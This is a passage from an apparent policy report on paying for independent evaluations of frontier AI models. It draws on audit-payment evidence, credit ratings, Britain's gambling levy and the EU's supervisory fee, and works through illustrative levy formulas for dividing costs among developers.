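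| Italy after the reform | Prefectures, by random draw | The municipality, within national limits | None | Disputed, though ties to mayors clearly weakened |

None of these studies tested a pool that pays auditors whom the audited firms still choose, and Duflo and colleagues expect such a pool to fail. A legislature that created an AI fund but let developers pick their own evaluators would therefore be relying on central payment, the part of the Gujarat package with the least evidence behind it.

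### Credit ratings and the board that never opened

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In most of the market, the company that issues a bond chooses the agency and pays for the rating, which is called "issuer pays". Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that turned mortgages into bonds could engage in "ratings shopping" by sounding out several agencies and hiring the one that offered the best grade. These banks also had plenty of repeat business to offer the agencies.

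In July 2008 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported that ten-month examinations of three major rating agencies had found significant weaknesses in how they rated such products. Bad ratings alone do not prove that payment caused the errors, since the agencies may also have misjudged the housing market.

Comparisons between agencies are more informative. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A general difference in strictness between the agencies would not obviously explain this pattern.

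Griffin and Tang (2011) found a similar problem inside a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt products was more accurate than the more business-minded team that assigned the ratings, and the difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

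This is probably the best evidence that the source of an assessor's income affects its judgement. But it compares agencies paid by issuers with agencies paid by investors, who are also customers with conflicts of interest. It therefore does not show how an agency would behave if a neutral fund paid it.

Congress came close to requiring an experiment of this kind. During the debate on the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, Senator Al Franken proposed a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured finance products, which are securities built from bundles of loans. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, so his plan was more like Italy's reform than Gujarat's pool.

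The final law was weaker. Section 939F, in the U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*, required the SEC to first study the conflicts of interest and the feasibility of having a utility or self-regulatory body assign the rating agencies. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system by rule, but only as it judged "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". The law firm Chapman's guide, *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, describes Franken's plan as the default unless the SEC found a better alternative.

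The SEC's staff delivered the study in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, they considered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme that helps agencies issue ratings without being hired by the issuer, and new ways of paying agencies to reward accuracy. The study made no definitive recommendations, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Special Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*. It proposed a roundtable as the next step. The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013, with a panel on each approach (SEC, *Credit Ratings Roundtable*), but no board was set up afterwards.

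Section 939F made it easy for the SEC not to act, because it set no date for the rule and left the SEC to judge whether one was necessary. Finance industry groups also opposed assignment as costly and untested. The second criticism was fair at the time, since the Gujarat results were not published until 2013. The SEC's inaction is therefore poor evidence that assignment fails, but it suggests that a legislature wanting a neutral body to choose AI evaluators should create that body in the law itself.

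### From factory chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat reform depended on cheap second measurements. An engineering college could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect a similar reading if the auditor had been honest. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI evaluations take a lot of time and money and that the methods are still developing.

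If two evaluators disagree about whether a model would deceive the people supervising it, one may be biased, or they may have designed different tests. Paying evaluators for agreement could therefore do harm, because the safest way to earn the bonus would be to copy the method the checker was likely to use. A fund could still pay for simpler checks, such as having a second evaluator rerun a fixed set of tests or reread a sample of saved transcripts, provided the developer had to make them available.

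Detecting bias also takes many measurements. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 readings from auditors' reports, so they could detect a pattern of bias even though individual measurements varied. If six frontier developers each underwent four evaluations a year, checking 20% of them would mean about five back-checks, perhaps one for each evaluator. A single disagreement would be very weak evidence about an evaluator's honesty. An AI fund would therefore have to repeat a much larger share of the evaluations, which would add considerably to the levy.

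Random assignment also has greater drawbacks when there are so few developers. Evaluators need time to learn how a developer's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this kind of initial learning takes long. In Italy, random assignment had larger benefits when the auditor had more expertise, and Vannutelli notes that it may remove bias but also lose knowledge. Rules for assigning AI evaluators would need to limit the draw to those competent to test the model.

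Pollution auditors in Gujarat also had a clear standard, so a particle reading of 170 was over the limit regardless of who took it. Many of the AI bills that Kalkar and colleagues review acknowledge that standards for judging AI systems are still lacking. An evaluator that wants to please a developer may not need to falsify anything, since it can choose an easier test or call a worrying result inconclusive. Paying from a pool would reduce the temptation, but a back-checker would find this leniency much harder to prove than a false number.

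AI models also change faster than factories. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluation of one version of a model should not count for the next without a fresh review, so even an accurate report may soon be out of date. Developers also may not act on an accurate report. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution when their regulator, which could have their electricity cut off, began to receive better information. An AI regulator would need a comparable power, such as the ability to delay a model's release, to expect the same response from developers.

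## Choosing between voluntary and compulsory contributions: Britain's gambling levy

Frontier developers could set up a pooled fund among themselves without waiting for a law. Britain relied for years on similar voluntary contributions from the gambling industry to pay for treatment and research into gambling harm. In April 2025 the government replaced them with a compulsory levy, the best-documented recent case of an industry making this switch. Neither system paid anyone to assess individual gambling companies, so the case is more useful for learning how to collect money than for learning whether evaluators become more honest.

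### A duty to give, but no set amount

Although the old system was called voluntary, the Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling operators in Great Britain, required them to contribute every year to at least one organisation involved in research, education or treatment, according to the government's guide, *Statutory gambling levy*. But operators could choose the amount, and some gave token sums. An operator that made £50 million from its customers could comply by giving £500, even if a competitor gave £500,000.

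GambleAware, a charity, collected operators' contributions and used them to commission prevention and treatment services across Great Britain. It also funded research, and gave the University of Bristol a five-year grant of £4 million to set up a research centre after independent experts judged competing universities' proposals against published criteria.

Operators could choose how much to give and to whom. A charity that annoyed them could therefore lose donations to a milder one, much as a strict pollution auditor in Gujarat could lose clients. Critics thought this had skewed the whole field. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that bookmakers used organisations willing to take their money to promote the idea of "responsible gambling", which focuses on the gambler rather than on addictive products.

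The piece contains no example of a donor changing a study's results, but donors would not need to if researchers with awkward questions rarely got funding.

GambleAware rejected such criticism. In 2025 its chief executive, Zoë Osmond, wrote to the chair of Parliament's Health and Social Care Committee to complain of "unsubstantiated claims" about its record and independence (SBC News, *GambleAware defends legacy against inaccuracies of Select Committee*, 2025). GambleAware also says it had campaigned for a statutory system for many years. If so, it was probably not content to depend on operators' goodwill.

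### How the compulsory levy works

*The Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* came into force on 6 April 2025. Ministers made them under section 123 of the Gambling Act 2005, so the power to impose a levy had existed for almost 20 years. Ministers had to consult the Gambling Commission and win a vote in each House of Parliament, but they did not need a new Act. Even so, the regulations took effect nearly 18 months after the government opened a public consultation in October 2023.

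Most operators pay a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they keep from bets after paying winnings. The rate depends on the type of gambling.

| Type of operator | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Most online operators; gambling software companies | 1.1% |
| Land-based casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| On-course bookmakers, adult gaming centres and land-based bingo | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting and makers of gaming machines | 0.1% |
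| Society lotteries (run for good causes) | 0.1% of what remains after prizes and good causes |

An online operator with a yield of £50 million therefore owes £550,000 a year, while a casino company with the same yield owes £250,000 and a bingo company £100,000. The National Lottery is exempt because it operates under its own law and already contributes to similar causes. Operators that would owe less than £10 pay nothing.

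The Gambling Commission sends invoices on 1 September, based on the previous financial year, and operators must pay by 1 October. For the first bill, it had only nine months of suitable data for most licences, so it multiplied the total by one and one-third to estimate a full year. A minister told the House of Lords that operators that refuse to pay risk losing their licences (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

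Half the money goes to treatment, which NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments commission. Another 30% goes to prevention, led in England by the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of the health department. The remaining 20% goes to research, mostly through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Operators no longer have any say in who receives their contributions.

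### More money, and less room to avoid paying

The government had expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, according to SBC News (2024), but it raised just under £120 million in its first year, the minister Ian Murray (2025) told Parliament. About 83% came from holders of remote licences, which cover online gambling, according to Murray's later written answer, *Gambling* (2025).

The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which oversees gambling policy, puts the first-year total at just over £239 million in its *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026). That is too high for a single year, because even the top rate of 1.1% on the industry's entire 2025–26 yield of £17.5 billion would raise only about £193 million. Since £239 million is almost exactly twice the ministers' figure, the accounts may include two years' charges.

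The second year's bill should be slightly larger. Evans (2026), in *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*, reports growth in the yield that the Commission used for its September 2026 invoices. If the mix of operators has not changed much, the levy would raise a little under £125 million.

Operators have been billed only twice, but the money already looks steadier than donations. Each operator now knows what it owes, as do its competitors, and none can stop paying without risking its British licence. UKRI has been able to plan a research programme of roughly £20–25 million a year until 2030, a commitment that a charity dependent on contributions of no fixed size could not safely have made.

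Some free riding continues under the levy, because unlicensed gambling sites pay nothing. The Gambling Commission has a separate £7 million budget in 2026–27 for dealing with illegal markets.

### Money in hand, but no decisions

GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026, as its trustees had planned after the government settled on a new system. By then operators had paid the first year's levy and the government had nearly £120 million to spend. Charities still faced a funding gap because the public bodies taking over from GambleAware were slow to decide who would get the money.

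OHID took applications for its first prevention grants between 14 January and 6 February 2026. Applicants learned the results 13 days before the new funding year began, according to the Gambling Lived Experience Network, a charity quoted in Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*. Some then had to work out whether they could keep operating.

DCMS responded with an emergency fund. Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reports that the fund offered three months of grants from 1 April to charities that had relied on the old system and failed to win money from the new one. DCMS acknowledged that tight timetables had created the risk of a funding gap. Charities could apply until 30 April, a third of the way through the grant period.

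GambleAware's last chief executive, Anna Hargrave, made broader complaints in a letter to MPs the day before the charity closed. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), the charity distributed £8.3 million in 2025–26 to stabilise services while the new commissioners were delayed. She warned that nobody would lead the new system and that no national strategy existed. NHS England had also rejected a single clinical reporting system, so services might not notice when a patient at risk of suicide moved between them.

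The emergency fund supports Hargrave's account of the delays, although she was defending an organisation that the government had chosen to replace and had reason to dwell on its successors' failings. SBC News (2026), which covers the gambling industry, also said that the transition was far from smooth and that critics of GambleAware's industry funding had often overlooked the national support network the organisation built.

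In May 2026 the government announced a bill that would abolish NHS England, according to SBC News' *Harms levy in limbo as NHS England abolition still on* (2026). If it passes, another body would have to take over commissioning gambling treatment in England, barely a year after NHS England began doing so.

### The same charities, under new rules

OHID made its first provisional awards in April 2026, offering £25.4 million over two years to 33 organisations. OHID's *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) required all applicants to refuse direct industry funding, apart from lottery money, from 1 April 2026 and to review any materials and methods they had adopted while taking money from the industry or GambleAware. By November the total had risen to £39.7 million for 40 organisations (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*).

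The largest award, just over £4 million, went to GamCare, a treatment charity that had grown on industry contributions. GamCare had built up a £16 million buffer to protect its services during the transition to the levy, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). LabourList complains that officials approved established charities with healthy reserves with little scrutiny, while rejecting newer, independent ones over unspecified problems with eligibility or due diligence.

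Officials understandably favoured experience, since vulnerable people were already using these services, but this means the voluntary system still influences who gets the levy's money. An AI fund would face the same difficulty, because the evaluators with the best track records would be those that developers had given access to in the past. A fund that simply rewarded experience would partly reproduce the developers' choices.

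### Has the research changed?

Researchers have started to ask different questions, but it is too early to know whether their conclusions will change. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* lists the levy's early research investments, including 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships and a national centre led by the University of Glasgow. Industry has no involvement in the centre. Several reviews look at what companies do, including one on restricting gambling marketing and another on sports sponsorship.

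Most of the new research has barely begun. The centre opened only in May 2026, and the partnerships are still small. One, led by the University of Plymouth, received £150,000 for an initial 12-month project.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that industry money kept GambleAware quiet. In her letter, Hargrave called for limits on sports sponsorship and a ban on gambling advertising before the watershed, the evening hour when British broadcasters may begin showing adult material. She cited a finding that people most exposed to gambling advertising were 2.3 times more likely to experience problem gambling in their lifetime. Operators would probably not have welcomed her letter. By then, however, the levy had replaced their contributions, so GambleAware no longer had donations to lose.

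A fair test would compare studies on the same question, such as how advertising affects young adults, from before and after the switch. Reviewers who did not know who had funded each study could judge how strong its methods were and how critical it was of the industry. Even then, harsher findings under the levy might reflect larger budgets or better data. Britain also changed the system for everyone at once, so there is no control group like the one in Gujarat.

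### The choice for AI

Under a voluntary AI fund, each developer is better off letting the others pay, even if all of them want more testing. Suppose there are six developers, and each dollar spent on testing saves the industry $3, spread evenly, by preventing accidents and a public backlash. A developer that contributes $1 gets back only 50 cents, while its five competitors share $2.50 without paying anything. If a law makes all six contribute $1, each gets back $3.

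Developers might still contribute to help their reputations, or to persuade a legislature that it doesn't need to act. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund shows that they sometimes do. But these motives could disappear when the fund does its job well.

Suppose the six developers each give $10 million a year to a pool, and one leaves after a critical report delays its new model. The other five must then pay $12 million each to keep the pool at $60 million, or let it shrink by a sixth. If a second developer leaves, the remaining four must pay $15 million each to keep the pool at the same size. Even if no developer leaves, the administrator knows what a departure would cost and may assign a developer a gentler evaluator to keep it in the pool. A voluntary pool can therefore move the pressure from evaluators to the administrator without removing it.

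This danger is probably greater in AI than it was in gambling. A study of gambling harm seldom singles out one operator, whereas an AI evaluation names a particular developer's model. There are also very few frontier developers, so each contribution matters more.

Contracts can reduce the risk. Developers could commit to three years of contributions and pay the full amount in advance into an account they do not control. A developer angered by a report in the first year could then refuse to renew, but could not take back what it had paid. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the developers least willing to be tested are probably the least likely to sign.

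The case for a voluntary pool is that it could be set up quickly. The six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 could instead agree to put the same money into a shared fund and let a neutral body choose the auditors. They would need contracts and an administrator, but no legislation. British ministers already had the legal power they needed for the gambling levy, but getting from the public consultation to the first prevention grants still took about two and a half years, far longer than frontier developers go between model releases.

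A legislature could also copy Britain's old licence condition, which would require developers to contribute but let them choose how much to give and to whom. Lawmakers could agree on this more quickly because they would have no rates to argue about, but it would invite token payments and let developers favour friendly recipients. If lawmakers want a compromise, they would do better to set a minimum contribution and give developers no choice over where it goes.

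It seems most practical to start with a voluntary pool and replace it later with a levy, provided that the legislature commits to the levy early. Britain's experience suggests that giving ministers the power to impose a levy is not enough, because they can leave it unused for decades while donations come in. A law could instead start the levy automatically on a fixed date, or sooner if a large developer leaves the pool or total contributions fall below, say, $50 million. The voluntary fund should keep paying evaluators until the new administrator has signed its first contracts. Otherwise, a developer could release a model untested because nobody had yet decided who should test it.

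## Deciding which firms pay, on what basis and how much

To charge a levy, officials need to decide how much to raise in total and how to divide it among developers. The method of division can affect a developer's bill more than the total does. In the worked example below, one developer owes either $1.6 million or $20 million towards the same $50 million fund, depending on whether officials base its share on capital spending or training compute.

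A legislature can set the charge in two ways. With a fixed rate, such as the 1.1% that most online gambling operators pay in Britain, each firm can predict its bill, and the fund gets whatever the rate produces. With a pro rata assessment, officials set the budget first and then divide it among the firms by size. Pro rata assessment suits evaluation better, because the number of models that need testing doesn't rise and fall with the industry's sales. But each firm's bill then depends on the size of the others.

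### Building the budget

A sensible budget starts from the work. Suppose an evaluation takes 12 specialists three months, at a full cost of $400,000 per person per year. That comes to $1.2 million. Model usage adds $400,000, roughly what METR used in the Hugging Face investigation, and secure facilities, legal advice and overheads add another $400,000. The evaluation then costs $2 million. Apart from METR's usage, these figures are invented, as are the quantities in this budget for four developers:

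| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 16 evaluations, four for each developer | $32 million |
| Four repeat evaluations by a second evaluator | $8 million |
| Payment into a reserve | $5 million |
| Administration | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$50 million** |

The reserve would pay for unscheduled work, such as an investigation after an incident. Once it is full, developers would only need to top it up, so the total could fall to $45 million in a year when little of the reserve is spent. Kalkar and colleagues also want the fund to pay for public reporting, better testing methods and grants to new evaluators, which would raise the total. They want the law to require payment in advance and to specify what happens to unused balances.

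An AI evaluation fund may well collect more than it spends, since experienced evaluators are scarce and it could be slow to hire them. The European Commission charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, and collects the money the year before it expects to spend it. It estimated its costs for 2025 at €58.2 million but spent only €42.6 million, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Late recruitment was one reason. The Commission will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027, which should reduce the platforms' next bills. Crediting AI developers with any surplus in the same way seems fair once the fund's reserve is full.

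### Dividing the budget

The basic formula is short:

**A firm's bill = the budget × the firm's base ÷ the sum of all liable firms' bases**

Suppose three firms have bases of 50, 30 and 20, and the budget is $50 million. They owe $25 million, $15 million and $10 million. If the first firm persuades the collector that its base is 40, the bases add up to 90 and the bills become $22.2 million, $16.7 million and $11.1 million. The other two firms make up the difference, so they have a reason to check the first firm's figure, if the collector publishes enough for them to do so.

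A floor, or minimum charge, ensures that even a small developer contributes to the fixed costs of overseeing it. The collector can charge the floor first and then use the formula to divide the remaining budget among firms. A cap, or maximum charge, can protect a firm that couldn't afford its share, or prevent one firm from supplying most of the fund's money. If a cap reduces one firm's bill, the collector must charge the others more or accept a smaller budget.

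### What to measure

Each possible base has a weakness that would matter for frontier AI.

| Base | Ease of measurement | Fit to risk | Stability | Scope for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Very easy | Poor | High until a firm joins or leaves | Staying below the threshold |
| Revenue | Easy for a whole group, harder for AI alone | Moderate if it counts only AI | Fairly high | Bundling AI with other products |
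| AI-related capital spending | Hard to separate from other spending | Moderate | Low, as building comes in bursts | Renting computers |
| Training compute | Depends on developers' own records | Fairly good for capability | Low, as large training runs are irregular | Splitting up training |
| Number of models | Easy once the law defines a new model | Good for workload, weaker for danger | Moderate | Calling a new model an update |
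| Market value | Easy for listed companies | Poor | Low | Staying private |

A large advantage of basing a levy on AI revenue is that accountants already audit revenue. But when a company adds an AI assistant to an office software subscription and raises the price, officials must decide how much of the subscription counts as AI revenue. The company has a strong incentive to argue for a small share.

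American audit regulators base listed companies' levies on market value. For a private developer, the nearest equivalent is the price investors paid in its latest funding round, which might be a year old.

Training compute is arguably the best proxy for danger, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. It is imperfect because a developer can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, by improving the training method or letting the model reason for longer when it answers.

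In 2023, Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on AI training to slow the development of very general AI, not to pay for tests. The tax rises with the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) and the amount of training data. A developer might try to reduce its bill by training a model in several small steps, so they also count the earlier training. Under the simplest version of their formula, a developer owes the same tax for ten steps as for one.

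An exemption for small training runs could reopen this loophole. If the first 20 units of every run were exempt, a developer would pay the levy on 80 units of a 100-unit run, but would pay nothing if it split the work into five runs of 20. The law would need to apply the exemption once per model, or once per developer each year.

Sammet and Wale compare their tax to one on carbon emissions. A commenter objected that a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times as much damage as one, so each can pay in proportion, whereas the danger from AI may depend far more on which company first trains a new kind of model.

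The objection that the base follows risk poorly is serious for a tax meant to discourage risky training. It matters less for a levy meant to pay for tests, because the fund administrator can send more evaluators to the most dangerous models regardless of who supplied the money. A $20 million bill would also be unlikely to deter a company that spends billions on training. For an evaluation fund, a base that officials can measure reliably is therefore more important than one that follows risk closely.

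The number of models tracks the fund's spending most closely. Kalkar and colleagues suggest setting fees by bands of expected workload, which would take account of model families, major changes, the access an evaluator needs and the complexity of the assessment. A developer would then pay less for a minor update than for a new model. The whole group should share the cost of repeat tests that follow a bad result, because charging the developer individually would again make its fee depend on the evaluator's findings.

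### The European Union's supervisory fee

The EU has already tried to divide a regulator's costs among a few very large technology companies. Its Digital Services Act has the Commission supervise platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. These companies have extra duties, including undergoing an independent audit and paying an annual supervisory fee (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

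The fee pays for the Commission's own work and not for the audits. The method, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 2.3.2023* (2023), has four steps:

1. The Commission estimates what supervision will cost next year.
2. It divides this among the services in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU, with an adjustment for any service that it supervises for only part of the year.
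3. It adds up the amounts for each company's services and cuts the total, if necessary, to 0.05% of the company's worldwide profit in the previous year. For a company that belongs to a group with combined accounts, the group's profit counts.
4. It charges whatever the cap has removed to companies still below their own caps, again according to users, and repeats this until nothing is left over.

Foo's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* describes the fee as 0.05% of net income, but that figure is the maximum the regulation allows.

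A company with no profit has a fee cap of zero. Suppose three platforms have equal numbers of users and supervision costs €60 million, so each initially owes €20 million. If the third made a loss, it pays nothing, even though it may need just as much supervision as the others, and the other two owe €30 million each. If the second also made only €50 billion in profit, its fee is capped at €25 million, and the first must pay the remaining €35 million.

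The Commission defends the cap as a measure of a company's capacity to pay. It uses accounts for the whole group partly because national experts said the profit from a single service is hard to identify. Group accounts also stop a company from lowering its cap by putting a platform in a subsidiary that earns little. If a company doesn't supply the necessary documents, the Commission assumes that the cap does not apply.

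The platforms' combined bill was €45 million for 2024 and €58 million for 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*). At the end of 2025 the Commission collected another €54.8 million for 2026. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal (2025, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*). These sums are small for such companies, but several have gone to court over how the Commission calculated their bills.

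### The dispute over counting users

The law required the Commission to divide the fee according to user numbers, but platforms counted their users in different ways and some kept their methods confidential. Respondents to the Commission's consultation in the winter of 2022–23 had pointed out the inconsistency. For the first fees, the Commission used estimates built on data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and described its calculation in an annex to each platform company's bill.

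Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, and the EU's General Court annulled both on 10 September 2025. But in *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court rejected TikTok's argument that the Commission should have relied on the platforms' own numbers. It accepted that a common method was fairer because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others.

The Commission lost because it had put the counting method in an annex to a fee bill. The count was an essential part of the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission makes under powers in the original law. Unlike an annex to a bill, a delegated act requires the Commission to consult experts from the member states before adopting it, and the European Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) can object to it.

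Neither company got its money back. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the judges had found no error in the duty to pay. They left the bills in force while the Commission corrected its method, for no more than 12 months after the judgments became final. They reasoned that immediately refunding every company with a similar case might have left the Commission without the money to do its job.

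According to Brussels Signal, the Commission said that the ruling required only a formal correction, but the Commission also appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act* dates the appeal in Meta's case to 20 November 2025. At the end of March 2026 the appeals in both cases were still pending, so the 12 months had not begun. By then the Commission counted eleven open cases about the fee, including challenges from Google, Amazon and the German retailer Zalando. All the companies had nevertheless paid their 2025 fees on time.

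The General Court did not decide whether the cap was lawful. TikTok had also objected to the use of group profits and to the rule that passes one company's shortfall to the others, but the court annulled the bill on TikTok's first argument and didn't need to consider the rest. A legislature that copied the EU's formula would therefore be adopting rules that the courts may still reject.

A frontier developer will soon be liable for the fee. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, based on 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU (see Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). A service becomes liable four months after the Commission notifies its owner, so OpenAI would owe for a day of 2026 at most. Its first substantial bill should arrive in late 2027. If OpenAI reports a loss for 2026,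 that bill will be zero and other companies will cover its share.

User numbers would be a poor base for a wider AI levy. Many people use a developer's model through another company's app, and the developer may not know how many. A new model that only the developer's staff can use might also need urgent testing, despite having almost no users.

### Ofcom's use of revenue

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, charges companies for the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act 2023, with each company's share based on its revenue. The fee applies to companies with at least £250 million a year in "qualifying worldwide revenue", which is what they earn worldwide from the regulated parts of their services. A company that earns less than £10 million a year in the United Kingdom is exempt.

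Under the British method, a chatbot company with £1 billion in qualifying revenue and a £2 billion loss would still owe its share to Ofcom, whereas its EU fee would be zero. Ofcom's approach also deals with conglomerates more directly, since a retailer that runs a small video service doesn't have to count its grocery sales. Bundled products would still cause arguments, because someone has to divide their revenue between the regulated and unregulated parts.

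Revenue seems a better basis for an AI levy than user numbers or profit. It is easier to verify than a count of users, and a levy on profit would collect nothing from developers that lose money, even though their models still need testing.

### Four developers and three bases

An example with two real companies and two invented ones shows how much the base matters. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and Meta had about $200 billion. At the start of 2026, Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115–135 billion. The example uses the midpoint of each range.

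Developers C and D are invented, as are all their figures and all four figures for training compute. Developer C is a specialist that rents most of its computers. Developer D publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each cell gives the base and then the bill for a $50 million budget.

| Developer | By revenue | By capital spending | By training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $400bn: **$31.3m** | $180bn: **$28.1m** | 30 units: **$15.0m** |
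| Meta | $200bn: **$15.6m** | $125bn: **$19.5m** | 20 units: **$10.0m** |
| Developer C | $30bn: **$2.3m** | $10bn: **$1.6m** | 40 units: **$20.0m** |
| Developer D | $10bn: **$0.8m** | $5bn: **$0.8m** | 10 units: **$5.0m** |

Equal shares would be $12.5 million each. Developer C does more training than anyone else but would owe very little under the first two bases. Its capital spending is low because a cloud company owns the computers it uses. If that company were Alphabet, a levy on capital spending would charge Alphabet for buying the computers and charge C almost nothing for training on them.

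Alphabet and Meta could fairly object to using total revenue, since most of theirs comes from advertising. Suppose only $45 billion of Alphabet's revenue and $15 billion of Meta's came from AI, while all of C's and D's did. The bills would be $22.5 million for Alphabet, $7.5 million for Meta, $15 million for C and $5 million for D. Developer C's bill would be more than six times as high as under total revenue, although its revenue is the same. With this much money involved, developers would argue for years about what counts as AI revenue, so the law should define it.

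A floor and a cap would also change the bills. Suppose the collector charges every developer $2 million, divides the rest of the budget by total revenue again, and caps each bill at 40% of the budget, or $20 million. Alphabet's bill before the cap is $28.25 million, so the collector moves $8.25 million to the others. This raises Meta's bill to $22 million, also over the cap, so the collector moves the extra $2 million to C and D. The final bills are $20 million each for Alphabet and Meta, $6.5 million for C and $3.5 million for D. The fund depends less on Alphabet, but D pays over four times what it would have paid under the simple formula.

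A two-part charge would probably be fairer. Each developer could pay for its own scheduled evaluations, and the group could split the cost of repeat tests, the reserve and administration according to AI revenue. In the example, each developer's four evaluations cost $8 million and the shared costs are $18 million, so Alphabet would owe $16.1 million, Meta $10.7 million, C $13.4 million and D $9.8 million.

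Under this arrangement, each developer would save $2 million by persuading officials that it needed one fewer evaluation. The administrator, not the developer, must therefore decide how many evaluations a model requires. Developers should still pay into the common fund before evaluators are assigned, so that no evaluator thinks of a particular developer as the one paying it.

### When a developer falls below the threshold

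Now suppose Developer C trains no new model above the legal threshold for a year and stops being liable. If its older models no longer need testing either, the fund saves four evaluations and one repeat, and the budget falls from $50 million to $40 million. The bills for the remaining developers change like this:

| Developer | By revenue | By capital spending | By training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
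| Alphabet | $31.3m to $26.2m | $28.1m to $23.2m | $15.0m to $20.0m |
| Meta | $15.6m to $13.1m | $19.5m to $16.1m | $10.0m to $13.3m |
| Developer D | $0.8m to $0.7m | $0.8m to $0.6m | $5.0m to $6.7m |

The other firms pay less under the first two bases, because C had been contributing much less than the $10 million it cost the fund. They pay a third more under the training-compute basis, because C had been contributing $20 million.

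The change is harsher if the administrator has already signed contracts for the year and cannot cut the budget. Alphabet's bill under a levy based on training compute would then rise from $15 million to $25 million. The reserve could cover some of the increase for a year, but would soon run out if C stayed below the threshold.

C's older models would probably still be in use, and might still need testing. A threshold that considered only the past year's training would exempt C from paying but leave the fund to do any testing. It would be better to keep a developer liable for as long as it offers a model that once crossed the threshold. The EU's adjustment for part of a year is also worth copying, so that a developer that withdrew its last covered model at the end of June would owe half a year's charge.

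Thresholds also create a problem for growing developers. If liability begins at $500 million in revenue, a developer that earns $499 million owes nothing, but another $2 million in sales could bring a bill for millions. Charging only for revenue above $500 million would remove most of this jump. A high minimum charge would restore it, so the minimum should probably rise over a developer's first few years. The law should also combine the figures of companies under common ownership, or a developer could avoid the levy by dividing its work among subsidiaries that each fall below the threshold.

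Some companies have contested the threshold itself. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their classification as very large platforms under the EU law, and Peers reports that they lost in the General Court and have appealed. A developer facing a levy would have similar reasons to sue, since winning would free it from the entire charge.

### Testing the 0.05% proposal

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a fixed rate instead of dividing a set budget among companies. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that selects and pays the evaluators. At that rate, a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion, the range they considered, would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund, so contributions would at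 first be voluntary.

Capital spending has since risen above that range. At a rate of 0.05%, Alphabet would contribute $90 million and Meta $62.5 million, based on their forecasts for 2026. The four developers in the example would together pay $160 million, more than three times the $50 million budget. A rate of about 0.016% would be enough to raise $50 million.

These sums may overstate what the proposal would raise, because they are based on forecasts of all capital spending, while the proposal covers only spending on general-purpose AI. If half of Alphabet's spending counted, it would owe $45 million. The same data centre may train a new model one month and serve search results and cloud customers the next, and Koivula and Tlaie do not explain how to separate these uses. Their own dollar estimate appears to use companies' total capital spending.

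They present the fund's automatic growth as an advantage, and the argument has some merit. More capable models may need longer and more expensive tests, and a fixed rate saves officials from defending a larger budget every year. They also point out that contributions of $10 million to $50 million would be similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

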